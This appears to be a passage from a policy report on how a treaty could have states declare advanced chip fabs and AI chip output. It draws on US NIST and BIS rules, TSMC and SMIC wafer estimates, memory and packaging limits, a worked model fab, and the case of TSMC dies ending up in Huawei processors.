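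The guardrails are too loose for a treaty in two respects. First, they let a fab increase its capacity by up to 5 per cent before the change counts as a material expansion. The fab imagined earlier, which processes 600,000 wafers a year, could therefore add 30,000, enough for 900,000 processors the size of the H100 at the yield assumed there. The tolerance makes sense for NIST, which wanted to leave room for ordinary upgrades, but in a treaty it would leave many AI chips unaccounted for.

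The other gap is that NIST allows companies to modernise production lines inside existing buildings, within the limits of export controls, if overall capacity stays the same. A fab could go from 28 nm to 7 nm without adding floor space, and its wafer capacity would probably fall, since newer processes need more steps per wafer. Capacity figures are therefore useful only when reported with the process they refer to.

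The guardrails make exceptions for "legacy" chips. Legacy logic means the 28 nm generation or older, which the rule equates with a gate length (roughly, the length of the switch in a transistor) of at least 28 nm in a planar transistor. Two commenters asked NIST to count every planar process of that generation as legacy, including improved versions. NIST refused because a company could then adapt its 28 nm process and expand in China under a legacy label. NIST also conceded that gate length no longer matches node names and that some highly advanced nodes have longer gates than their names suggest, so non-planar chips never count as legacy. A planar 22 nm process, typically an improved version of 28 nm, could be neither legacy under the guardrails nor advanced under the export rules.

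### Which fabs each line would catch

Chipmakers advertise their processes, so the list of companies is easier to compile than the number of their plants. These are the main ones that make logic chips at each level:

| Line | Companies with fabs at or beyond it | Other products of these fabs |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SMIC, and Rapidus in Japan (trial production) | Phone and computer processors, network switches |
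| 16/14 nm | The same, plus GlobalFoundries and UMC | Wi-Fi and mobile radio chips, car processors |
| 28 nm | The same, plus Hua Hong in China and STMicroelectronics in Europe, among others | Microcontrollers, display drivers, camera chips |

The table understates how many plants a lower line would add, because older or more specialised fabs of companies already on the list would also count. For example, TSMC's first plant at Kumamoto in Japan, which Sony and the car-parts maker Denso partly own, makes 28 nm and 22 nm chips. It would appear only under the lowest line.

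Scher and Thiergart's figure of fewer than 20 plants in 2024 is a reasonable guide for the most advanced chips. Counts at 16/14 nm and 28 nm would have to come from commercial databases such as the World Fab Forecast from SEMI, an industry association. NIST used that database to estimate that its guardrails would affect fewer than ten companies, but that estimate covers only companies from outside the countries of concern that have plants there, not all the world's fabs.

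A treaty that listed only fabs at 7 nm or below would miss some that can make powerful AI chips. GlobalFoundries used a 14 nm process to make the first AI processor from Groq, an American designer. Groq advertised this data-centre chip at 750 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a TPP of 6,000, which is above the main US limit of 4,800. The case for including 28 nm fabs is weaker. Exceeding the US limit, which is about a third of the TPP of one H100, would take seven of Google's 2015 dies in one package. A state could do this, but it would have little reason to if it had access to any newer fab. At least one draft treaty nevertheless draws its line at 28 nm.

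The DRAM criteria would also add to the list memory plants run by Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and China's CXMT. The flash criterion would add Kioxia in Japan and YMTC in China, which make chips for data storage. BIS had military reasons to include flash, but a treaty on AI chips could leave it out, since a flash line produces neither processors nor HBM.

### Memory and packaging

The H100 has five working HBM stacks, each with eight memory dies. The phone-processor fab could make 150,000 processors a month, but to finish them its owner would need 750,000 stacks a month, or six million memory dies. The stacks would have to come from plants that use a different process and mostly belong to other companies. The owner would also need a packaging plant that could join that many stacks to processors each month.

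In December 2024 BIS placed separate controls on certain high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because advanced AI models need its capacity and speed. Section 744.23 largely leaves out packaging, because its definition of production excludes assembly, testing and packaging steps that don't change a chip's technology level. Equipment for an ordinary packaging plant therefore doesn't need a licence under this part of the rule, even if the plant handles processors from an advanced fab. The CHIPS guardrails do cover packaging plants, and they distinguish ordinary packaging from advanced three-dimensional methods, such as those that connect dies with through-silicon vias. The guardrails' approach to packaging would be a better model for a treaty whose parties want to know how many AI chips a state could finish.

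That would add many companies. When BIS looked for firms that package or test logic chips at 16/14 nm and below, it approved 24 headquartered outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, including foundries such as TSMC and Samsung. Many of them may lack the equipment to join HBM to a processor, so a declaration limited to that technique would cover fewer companies.

A shortage of HBM does not rule out AI chip production either. Groq's processor used no HBM and held its working data in memory on the die. That memory is fast but small, so operators had to spread a large language model over hundreds of chips. A declaration that listed only fabs with a supply of HBM would miss logic fabs that could make chips of this type.

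### Phone, car and network chips

The main objection to a capability-based declaration is that it would burden plants that have little to do with AI. Most advanced fabs make phone, computer, car or network chips, and some have never made an AI processor. The 33 designers that BIS approved in 2025 as customers for chips at 16/14 nm and below include Boeing, Nokia, the car-chip makers NXP and Infineon, and the disk-drive maker Western Digital. The fabs that supply these companies would have to admit inspectors because of what they might one day make. A government might also suspect that its rivals wanted the inspections so they could learn how its fabs achieved their yields.

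Supporters of declaring by fab capability can reply that advanced fabs are few, large and hard to hide. BIS made fabs responsible for reporting on sales of advanced chips because only "a small number" of them can make chips above the 3A090.a limit, whereas their customers and packaging companies are far more numerous. NIST argued that an expansion is unlikely to go unnoticed because new capacity requires expensive equipment, takes several years to bring into operation and attracts trade press coverage.

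NIST was considering commercial companies that had accepted American money. A government building a secret fab could silence its own press, but it would still have to obtain hundreds of specialised machines, many from a handful of foreign suppliers, and power and staff the plant for years. The argument is much less reassuring about a known fab that changes its products, because the building and deliveries may look much the same from outside. It also weakens as the threshold moves from 7 nm to 28 nm, because there are more such plants and more of their equipment is available second-hand.

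The burden on each plant could be small if the declaration covered only location, processes and annual wafer capacity. Some companies already publish most of this. UMC's quarterly investor reports, for example, list the wafer capacity of each fab and the range of processes it runs.

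## How much of an advanced fab's output is AI chips?

Foundries are more willing to publish their wafer capacity than the share of it that becomes AI chips. TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Every quarter, TSMC reports its revenue by process and by market, but not how many wafers it uses for each type of product. Outsiders have to estimate this, and their estimates depend heavily on whether they count wafers or revenue.

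### Wafers and revenue at TSMC

The most detailed wafer estimates for 2025 come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It looked at the 3 nm to 5 nm processes, which the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) use for their leading products. Epoch estimated total wafer output by dividing TSMC's revenue from these processes by an estimated price per wafer, then scaling up the result to include other foundries. It calculated the four designers' wafer use from estimated chip sales, the size of each die and the fraction of dies that work. It estimated that they used about 12 per cent of the wafers.

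A fuller model in the methodology for Epoch AI's dataset on chip components puts their share at about 10 per cent in 2025, up from 7.1 per cent in 2024. Both this result and the earlier one imply that the four designers used roughly 400,000 wafers. The percentages differ because the earlier one uses world output from an earlier period, 3.2 to 3.5 million of these wafers a year, while this one uses a total of about 3.8 million. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four designers combined.

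TSMC's own figure is higher. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said AI accelerators made up a "high-teens percent" of the company's 2025 revenue. Much of the difference comes from packaging. Epoch estimates that the four designers' chips needed $7.0 billion of logic wafers and $8.3 billion of CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), TSMC's technology for joining processors to HBM, so TSMC earns more from packaging these chips than from making the silicon.

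Those two sums amount to 12.5 per cent of TSMC's $122 billion revenue and leave $5 billion to $8 billion of its AI revenue unexplained. Some of that probably came from designers outside the four. If all of it had paid for additional 3 nm to 5 nm wafers, AI's share of those wafers would have been around 20 per cent, which is a generous upper limit for 2025.

High-performance computing, the market category in which TSMC puts AI accelerators, is a worse proxy because it also includes processors for ordinary computers and servers. It accounted for 58 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2025 and 66 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). For the third quarter, Zheng (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, gives 68 per cent. Revenue also overstates the newest processes' share of output, because their wafers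 cost the most. Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026) notes that 2 nm and 3 nm chips brought in 41 per cent of revenue that quarter but made up a fairly small part of the 4.476 million wafers shipped.

AI's share of wafers has since risen, most visibly at 3 nm. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that AI-related wafers make up just under 60 per cent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and will reach 86 per cent in 2027, The Decoder reports. These figures are not directly comparable with Epoch's 10 per cent, because they leave out the 5 nm family, which Nvidia used for its 2025 chips, and "AI-related" may cover more than accelerators.

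Dividing TSMC's revenue from each process in the second quarter of 2026 by Epoch's wafer prices gives a rough estimate that 3 nm wafers were about 44 per cent of the combined 3 nm and 5 nm total. If nearly 60 per cent of the 3 nm wafers were for AI, and no 5 nm wafers were, AI's share of the total would be about 26 per cent. If SemiAnalysis is right, the real share must be higher, because some AI chips still use 5 nm.

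Even so, a large part of this capacity makes other things. SemiAnalysis estimates that moving a quarter of TSMC's 3 nm smartphone wafers to AI would yield about 700,000 more Nvidia Rubin processors or 1.5 million more Google processors. This is already happening to some extent, because higher memory prices have weakened demand for phones and TSMC is allocating the spare wafers to AI customers.

Capacity is also moving between processes. According to *An International Agreement*, most AI chips in 2025 were made on TSMC's 5 nm family of processes, which probably only two or three plants could run. TSMC is now converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm work and building three more 3 nm fabs, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Capacity May Hit 180K Wafers by 2026* (2026) relays a projection that the Taiwanese 3 nm fabs will handle 180,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up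 from 120,000 to 130,000 a year earlier. TSMC also sends 3 nm wafers to other fabs for some of their layers, according to The Decoder. A treaty that required each fab to report its output would need a rule for which fab reports these wafers.

### SMIC and Huawei's Ascend chips

Estimates for China are much less certain. Gulf News reports that Huawei designs the Ascend AI processors and SMIC makes dies for them on an enhanced 7 nm process. SemiAnalysis puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls these figures conservative. It forecasts that Ascend production will need at most 20,000 wafers a month, or 44 per cent of the 2025 capacity.

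SemiAnalysis also writes that this many wafers would produce "millions" of Ascend dies a month, which looks too high. Several million a year is more believable. Each of the two logic dies in Huawei's 910C measures about 665 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI. About 80 dies of that size fit on a wafer, so 20,000 wafers would hold about 1.6 million, including defective ones.

Huawei's reported plans for 2026 give a lower estimate. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) reports that people who told Bloomberg about the plans expected Huawei to make about 600,000 910Cs that year, twice as many as in 2025, and as many as 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes its yield, so the number of wafers needed is a guess. SMIC would need 40,000 wafers for the year if half the dies work, and 100,000 if a fifth do. Those figures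 are 6 and 16 per cent of the year's total if SMIC's capacity rises steadily from 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month during 2026.

Ascend's share of SMIC's advanced wafers could therefore be between 6 and 44 per cent. The high figure is the most SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei would need, and the low one assumes that Huawei only meets its target and that SMIC's yield is respectable. Neither figure includes AI chips other than Ascend. According to Tom's Hardware, Cambricon, another Chinese designer, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026 and competes for the same wafers with Huawei's processors and with phone chips.

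Counting finished Ascends would not narrow the range much, because many of them contain dies from Taiwan. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. The Decoder, which reports these figures, also says that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC dies despite the export controls and was using them in both years' production. An estimate of SMIC's output based on a Chinese declaration of finished chips would therefore have included dies that TSMC made.

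Production time adds a further error. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that a SMIC wafer takes around eight months to become a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. An accurate count of Ascends finished in September would therefore reflect decisions SMIC made in January.

### One fab under both declarations

A model fab shows how far apart the two declarations can be. It runs a 5 nm process and makes mostly phone processors, but a tenth of its wafers carry accelerators identical to the H100. These are the assumptions:

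| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started each month | 40,000 | Invented |
| Share of wafers for accelerators | 10 per cent | Close to Epoch AI's average for 2025 |
| Dies per wafer | 60 | Approximate figure for the H100 |
| Dies that work | Two in three | Within Epoch AI's range of 50 to 85 per cent |
| TPP of each working die | 15,800 | Same as the H100, with no slower versions |
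| Chips lost in packaging | None | Simplification; the usual loss is 1 to 5 per cent |
| Wafers a month after conversion | 40,000 | Simplification |

Each accelerator wafer yields 40 working dies, so the fab's present production is:

*40,000 wafers × 10% × 40 dies = 160,000 chips a month*

At 15,800 TPP each, the 160,000 chips total about 2.5 billion TPP. The state would include these chips in an output-based declaration, but not the phone processors on the other 36,000 wafers.

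A capability-based declaration would list a 5 nm fab that can start 40,000 wafers a month, and the reader would have to work out its potential AI chip output. If the fab used every wafer for accelerators, ignoring the time needed to switch, it would make 1.6 million chips a month, or 25 billion TPP. It would use 480,000 wafers a year, more than the roughly 400,000 that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used in 2025.

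Yield changes these figures considerably. In the table each chip is one H100-equivalent.

| Dies that work | Chips a month now | TPP a month now | Chips a month, fully converted | TPP a month, fully converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 72,000 | 1.1 billion | 720,000 | 11.4 billion |
| 50 per cent | 120,000 | 1.9 billion | 1,200,000 | 19.0 billion |
| Two in three | 160,000 | 2.5 billion | 1,600,000 | 25.3 billion |
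| 85 per cent | 204,000 | 3.2 billion | 2,040,000 | 32.2 billion |

Full conversion multiplies output by ten in every row only because the table assumes the same yield for converted wafers as for existing ones. A real fab might get lower yields on the converted wafers at first. If two-thirds of dies still worked on the 4,000 wafers that already carry accelerators, but only 30 per cent worked on the other 36,000, total output would be 808,000 chips a month, about half of the 1.6 million expected with equal yields.

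The fab's record with phone processors would not be enough to establish what share of its AI chips work. Defects land more or less at random on a wafer, so a large die is more likely to have one. If 90 per cent of phone processors work, then under a simple model only about 43 per cent (0.9 to the power of eight) of dies eight times as large will work. Designers can sell partly faulty dies in slower models or make the dies smaller. Huawei's Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, while the 910C has two of 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made them smaller to improve yield, since it now depends much more on SMIC.

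An inspector who knew the fab's wafer capacity exactly could still be wrong by a factor of two or three about the number of working dies. An output-based declaration avoids this error if the fab or its customer counts the dies after testing. If the state reports wafers and leaves the other parties to apply a yield, their estimate of working dies can have the same error.

### Memory and packaging as limits

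The 1.6 million figure is for dies, and the fab's owner could turn far fewer than that into usable accelerators. An H100 carries 80 gigabytes of HBM, so finishing them all would take 128 million gigabytes a month, or about 1.5 billion a year. At the $12 to $15 per gigabyte that Epoch uses for an older generation of HBM, a year's memory would cost $18 billion to $23 billion, more than half of the 2025 world market of about $35 billion. The fab's actual share would probably be larger, because newer memory tends to cost more per gigabyte.

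Packaging capacity would be nearly as hard to find. CoWoS mounts the processor and its memory on an interposer, a thin base of silicon that TSMC also makes on 300-millimetre wafers. The H100's processor and memory stacks cover roughly 1,500 square millimetres, so about 25 to 30 packages fit on each wafer. The converted fab would need 53,000 to 64,000 packaging wafers a month. According to industry estimates collected by Epoch, TSMC's entire CoWoS capacity was 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and is expected to reach 90,000 to 110,000 a year later.

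The input that would run out first has changed from CoWoS to HBM. Epoch estimates that the four big designers took 99 per cent of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025, but only 84 per cent in the last quarter, after TSMC had expanded it. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97 per cent at the end of 2025.

At the end of 2025, HBM was a tighter limit than packaging. Based on Epoch's figures, the 3 per cent of HBM that the four designers did not take was worth about $110 million a month, enough for 93,000 to 117,000 H100s. The remaining CoWoS capacity, about 10,000 wafers a month, would have packaged 250,000 to 300,000. If customers had already secured memory for the fab's existing 160,000 accelerators, its owner could have finished around 260,000 a month in total, about a sixth of the figure for full conversion. Even this total is optimistic because, as Epoch warns,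 other companies were using some of the remaining memory and packaging.

Epoch's series stops at the end of 2025, and the order may have changed since. In June 2026, Chen's *AI hands foundries pricing power* (2026) predicted long shortages of both CoWoS and HBM. In September, Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) reported that 3 nm and 2 nm wafers were also scarce. In October, TSMC's finance chief still described demand for CoWoS as strong, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Wafers are now one of the limits on the industry as a whole. But the model fab would get its wafers by dropping phone processors, so its limits would still be memory and packaging.

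These limits apply when companies honour their contracts. Only three companies share the HBM market, and TSMC does about 90 per cent of advanced packaging, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain bottlenecks. A government with one of these companies on its territory could order it to abandon foreign customers and serve the converted fab first. Other governments would have to rely on imports or a stockpile, or build their own HBM industry.

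Wccftech reported that Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. Huawei's Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so if Huawei had received every one, it could have finished about 1.4 million 910Cs. That is slightly more than the 1.3 million Ascends of all kinds that SemiAnalysis estimated for 2024 and 2025 together. Huawei has also announced its own HBM with the memory maker CXMT, but Tom's Hardware says it is unclear how quickly CXMT can increase production.

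Surplus dies remain a risk even when memory is short, because they can be stored. Huawei used its stock of TSMC dies in production for two years. The model fab's owner could likewise store a million unfinished processors and package them when memory arrived. If the treaty counted only finished packages, the declared output would not include these processors until they were packaged.

### Wrong conclusions about the model fab

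The fab could double its declared output of 160,000 AI chips a month without a new building by moving another 4,000 wafers a month from phone processors to accelerators, as long as the yield held up. Someone who read only the output-based declaration might take 160,000 as a measure of the fab's size and conclude that the state would have to build another plant to double production. The reader might also add 160,000 usable accelerators to the state's inventory every month. If the state had counted dies as they left the fab, and the memory for a quarter of them had not arrived, the reader's estimate would be 40,000 too high after one month.

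The capability-based declaration could lead to a much larger overestimate. A reader could multiply 40,000 wafers by 40 dies per wafer and conclude that the state could add 1.6 million H100s a month, about six times the roughly 260,000 that the fab's owner could have finished with the memory available in late 2025. A reader who knew that the fab's main customers were phone companies might instead assume that it produced no accelerators. The entry would also stay the same if the fab doubled its accelerator wafers to 8,000 the following year.

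## What can a fab know about the performance of the chips it makes?

The calculations for the model fab assumed that its operator knew which wafers carried accelerators. A real foundry may have to rely on what the customer tells it. Under US export controls, a foundry has to know whether a chip exceeds the 3A090 limits before shipping it to China. By January 2025 BIS had concluded that foundries often could not find this out, and it explained why in a new rule for foundries and packaging companies (BIS 2025). The rule is probably the best evidence available on what a fab can establish about its own products.

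### Why the customer's figures are not enough

The designer chooses everything that determines a chip's TPP, including the clock speed. A designer who wants to evade the controls has a reason to understate the TPP, and BIS had seen "persistent efforts" to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

The foundry receives the layout, but according to BIS, the contract may prohibit it from analysing the customer's design file. Designers have good reason to insist on this, since the foundry also works for their competitors. BIS adds that performance can be hard to assess from a design file even when the foundry is allowed to look at it. An engineer could probably recognise large blocks of repeated arithmetic units, but the layout doesn't determine how fast the customer will run them. The chip with 100,000 units in the earlier example had a TPP of 4,800 at 1.5 billion steps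 a second, but it would have a TPP of 3,200 at a billion steps a second.

Packaging can also raise a chip's performance after the die has left the fab. BIS describes a customer who orders a die just small enough to avoid suspicion, then hires an OSAT to build it into a product that exceeds the limits. Two dies with a TPP of 3,000 each make a package with a TPP of 6,000, even though the foundry never made a die above the 4,800 limit. Legitimate designers also put several dies in one package, so an order for medium-sized dies is not evidence that the customer plans to evade the limits.

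BIS previously relied on "red flags". In October 2023 it told foundries to investigate any product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM before shipping it. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the 3A090 limits. For example, Nvidia says the H100 has 80 billion transistors, which gives it about 200 TPP per billion transistors. A chip with the same ratio would reach 4,800 TPP with only 24 billion transistors.

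BIS therefore settled on the process node and the number of transistors, which do not measure performance but can be verified without relying on the customer's honesty. The foundry can verify the node immediately, and the foundry and the OSAT can verify the number of transistors by exchanging information.

### How the presumption works

BIS presumes that any logic chip a foundry makes at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors at any node, is a 3A090.a chip designed or marketed for data centres. The presumption covers a 14 nm television chip as well as an H100. The foundry or OSAT must obtain any licence that a data-centre 3A090.a chip would need, unless it can rebut the presumption.

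One way to rebut the presumption is to show who designed the chip. BIS "approved" 33 designers after vetting them, and it accepts their own statements of TPP and performance density. It also created a category of "authorized" designers, who had to be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country on either of two BIS lists, which consist mostly of members of international export-control regimes. These designers could not have a parent company in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, and they had to give information to their foundry, which would pass it on to BIS.

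For any other designer, the outcome depends on the number of transistors in the finished package. If the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other excluded countries, it can attest that the count is below a limit. If an OSAT packages the chip, the attestation must come from one of the 24 companies BIS has approved. BIS reasons that whoever assembles the package knows what is in it.

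The limit depends on the year of shipment and on whether the package contains HBM:

| Year of shipment | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | No separate figure in BIS's explanation |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The increases presumably allow for ordinary chips gaining transistors over time. BIS kept the limit at 30 billion for chips with HBM because that memory is a strong sign of an AI processor. The missing figure for 2028 may be an oversight. An exporter could ask BIS about it, but treaty parties would have to negotiate an answer.

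BIS expected the whole arrangement to produce only 375 more licence applications a year. Most of the world's advanced chips come from designers that were already approved or could easily be authorized, so the presumption was a serious obstacle mainly for companies BIS knew little about.

### Estimating transistors from the size of a die

Nobody has to count transistors. BIS defines an approximate figure for each die:

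*approximated transistor count = transistor density × die area in square millimetres*

Transistor density here means the number of transistors that the process can fit in a square millimetre, however the designer uses the space. The foundry knows this figure for its own process and can measure the die's area. For a package with several dies, it adds up the estimates for each die.

TSMC's 7 nm process fits roughly 90 million transistors in a square millimetre, by common estimates. A 300-square-millimetre die therefore counts as 27 billion transistors, and the packager could attest that it is below the limit. Two such dies in one package count as 54 billion, so the presumption would stand. A single 400-square-millimetre die counts as 36 billion. Without HBM, the same chip would be over the limit in 2027 but under it in 2029.

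A designer can't reduce this estimate by lowering the clock speed, disabling some of the units or leaving part of the die sparse, but the estimate is usually too high. For example, the H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, an average of 98 million per square millimetre, and its process can fit considerably more. For an inspector, a cautious estimate based on two facts the fab already has may still be more useful than an exact transistor count that requires the design.

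The greater weakness is that transistor counts measure how much circuitry a chip has, but not what the circuitry does. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors, more than the H100. This wasn't a problem under the US rule because Apple is an approved designer, but a treaty that counted every chip with more than 30 billion transistors would include many laptop processors.

The transistor count can also miss advanced AI chips, which is a more serious error. Groq's 14 nm processor had a TPP of 6,000 but only about 26.8 billion transistors, which is below the limit for every year in the table. BIS wrote that a chip below the transistor limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. That may be true of most designs, but Groq's processor was already an exception. The control list would still cover such a chip because of its performance, but a foundry that relied on the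 transistor count would have no reason to suspect it.

### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors

BIS said the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips was "not hypothetical". It did not name a case, but one had become public three months earlier. Since 2020, US rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei without a licence. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a die made by TSMC. Press reports traced the die to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and in January 2025 BIS put the company on the Entity List.

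The Decoder reported a stock of more than 2.9 million dies, which is an outside estimate and not an official finding. Making that many would take some 36,000 wafers even if every die worked. The fab imagined earlier, which makes 50,000 wafers a month, could have produced them in about three weeks.

Suppose Taiwan had been declaring its AI chip output under a treaty at the time, and TSMC had compiled the declaration from its customers' performance figures. If Sophgo had given a TPP below the limit, the declaration would have left out all of these dies. Taiwan would have signed a false declaration in good faith, and an inspector who checked it against TSMC's order book would have found no discrepancy.

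TSMC did know the facts that the 2025 rule uses, which are the 7 nm process and the size of the dies. For a die of 665 square millimetres, the size of the logic dies in the later 910C, the rule's formula gives about 60 billion transistors, twice the limit. Under the 2025 rule, TSMC would have had to presume that the die was an AI chip, and Sophgo could not have qualified as an authorized designer. The 2023 red flag was less likely to have stopped the order, because it concerned products that also contained HBM, and a bare die contains none.

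A capability-based declaration would have listed TSMC's 7 nm fabs correctly throughout, but it would not have shown who received the dies. It could still have given inspectors the right to visit those fabs, where they might have asked why a small designer needed so many very large dies. The evidence actually came from a finished product in China, after TSMC had delivered the dies. Taking chips apart is therefore a useful check on a declaration, but it requires obtaining the chips.

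### The chip industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members account for more than 99 per cent of the US chip industry by revenue, responded in March 2025 with *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association on the Interim Final Rule* (2025). The SIA accepted that export controls were necessary but asked BIS to exempt several kinds of chip and correct what it saw as practical mistakes.

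The most damaging of these concerned timing. When the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry needs the OSAT's attestation before it can ship the wafers. But the OSAT hasn't received the wafers yet, so it can only attest to the package it plans to make. SIA called an accurate statement about the final package "impossible" at this stage and asked BIS to drop the requirement for shipments to approved OSATs. BIS had chosen the transistor count because the OSAT could check it, but according to SIA, the rule required that check too early. A treaty could address this by requiring one report when the dies leave the fab, another when the packages are finished, and a comparison of the two.

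SIA also pointed out that BIS would consider approving companies that only test chips, although in practice only the company that packages a chip can confirm the number of transistors. It proposed limiting approval to companies that design or package chips. Inspectors would likewise learn little about the contents of a package from a testing plant alone.

SIA also asked for an exemption for all chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be useful for training AI. This would have exempted many phone, car and network chips. However, a 10-billion-transistor chip with the H100's ratio of computing rate to transistors would have a TPP of nearly 2,000 on about 100 square millimetres. Its performance density would be far above 5.92, so a data-centre version would fall under 3A090.a. A real chip that small might do worse, because memory connections take up a larger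 share of the die, but eight of them could come close to an H100. SIA offered a narrower exemption for chips without HBM or equivalent features, such as direct connections between dies. That version is easier to defend because it doesn't exempt the chips a designer could most easily combine.

Customers often save money on prototypes by sharing a "multi-project wafer", which typically yields a few hundred dies of each design. SIA asked BIS to exempt these wafers or, failing that, to exempt up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer on each production run. Ten wafers hold about 600 dies the size of the H100, but around 4,000 dies of 150 square millimetres, so the two limits are equivalent only for very large chips. A treaty with a per-run exemption would also need an annual ceiling, because a state could otherwise order many runs. SIA has a stronger case for exempting the test chips that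 a foundry makes to check its own process, because those chips return to the foundry and customers don't use them.

SIA also asked BIS not to count dummy transistors, which do no computing and which designers add so that the manufacturing steps affect the whole die evenly. But the BIS formula multiplies the die's area by the process's maximum density, so the count is the same whether the transistors in a given square millimetre are real, dummy or missing. To exclude dummy transistors, BIS would have to go back to the design file, which the formula was meant to avoid.

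SIA's last request was that BIS treat all subsidiaries of an approved OSAT as approved. If BIS refused, SIA wanted the parent to be able to attest for a packaging site in China or another arms-embargoed country. The parent would then be vouching for employees and records under another government's control. It may well supervise the site properly, but such sites would be the part of the supply chain that treaty inspectors most needed to check.

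BIS's next amendment to this part of the rule, in April 2026, changed a date and did not take up any of these points.

### From measuring chips to vetting designers

Under the 2025 rule, a designer in an eligible country could be authorized without applying to BIS, as long as its foundry reported on it. From 13 April 2026, it would also have had to apply for approved status, and its authorization would have lapsed 180 days after it applied. Six days before that deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December to give companies more time to apply and the agency more time to process applications. A company that applies on the last day can therefore remain authorized until late June 2027. BIS expected the extension to lead to about 20 more approved designers.

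BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened the rule for designers in certain countries by giving foundries and OSATs fewer ways to rebut the presumption. The aim was to let the US government oversee companies that use advanced fabs in third countries. The change took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

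According to National Law Review, foundries and OSATs can no longer use the transistor count if the chip's designer, or its ultimate parent, is in one of the countries that BIS singles out over national security, missile technology or arms embargoes, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. These designers generally have to be approved or authorized. The rule also requires a licence for 3A090.a chips made for any designer that is neither approved nor authorized, even if exports to the destination country would not otherwise need one.

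Holland & Knight points out that a designer headquartered outside Taiwan and the countries on the two BIS lists can't be authorized. This affects Israel in particular, whose advanced-chip designers face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

The South Korean technology newspaper ETNews attributes the change to designers deliberately splitting dies. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026) describes a concern that Chinese-owned front companies in South-East Asia could divide a design into pieces below the transistor limit and order them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. It adds that the companies using the transistor route had mostly been smaller designers without approved status. Six of the 24 approved OSATs are Korean, so the newspaper expected Korean packagers as well as Samsung's foundry to lose business.

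This is a partial retreat from BIS's reasoning in January 2025, when it preferred facts that a foundry could verify to claims that a designer could make. For the countries it now distrusts most, BIS relies instead on its own vetting of the designer. That is understandable if it thinks designers there can keep each package below the limit and combine the packages later, because measuring a single package would not reveal the plan. Under this approach, a foundry may be unable to ship a chip even if it knows exactly how small the chip is.

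Within days, TSMC had held back several shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checked whether they complied, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. An unnamed source told Nikkei that the rule affected phone processors and chips for self-driving cars. The presumption at 16/14 nm dates from January 2025, although Tom's Hardware treats it as new. In November, some foundry customers lost the easiest way to rebut the presumption.

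### When the state is the customer

A treaty could adopt several parts of this system with little change. Inspectors at a fab could establish the node, measure the dies and count the wafers without seeing any design files. They would then know how much advanced silicon the fab was making for each customer and in what die sizes. The treaty could presume that every die above a certain size was an AI chip until the state showed otherwise, perhaps by letting an independent laboratory test finished samples, as BIS has required since January 2026 for H200-class exports to China. The state could instead keep a design secret and count the chips as AI chips.

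The foundry reports in the 2025 rule could also serve as a template for an output-based declaration. Every quarter, a foundry must tell BIS which 3A090.a chips it has sold for authorized designers, listing the designer, the product name, the model number if known and the quantity. It must also fill out a questionnaire about each designer, covering points such as whether the final destination is a freight company and whether anyone is paying more than the chips are worth. Treaty negotiators would want to add the die area and the node.

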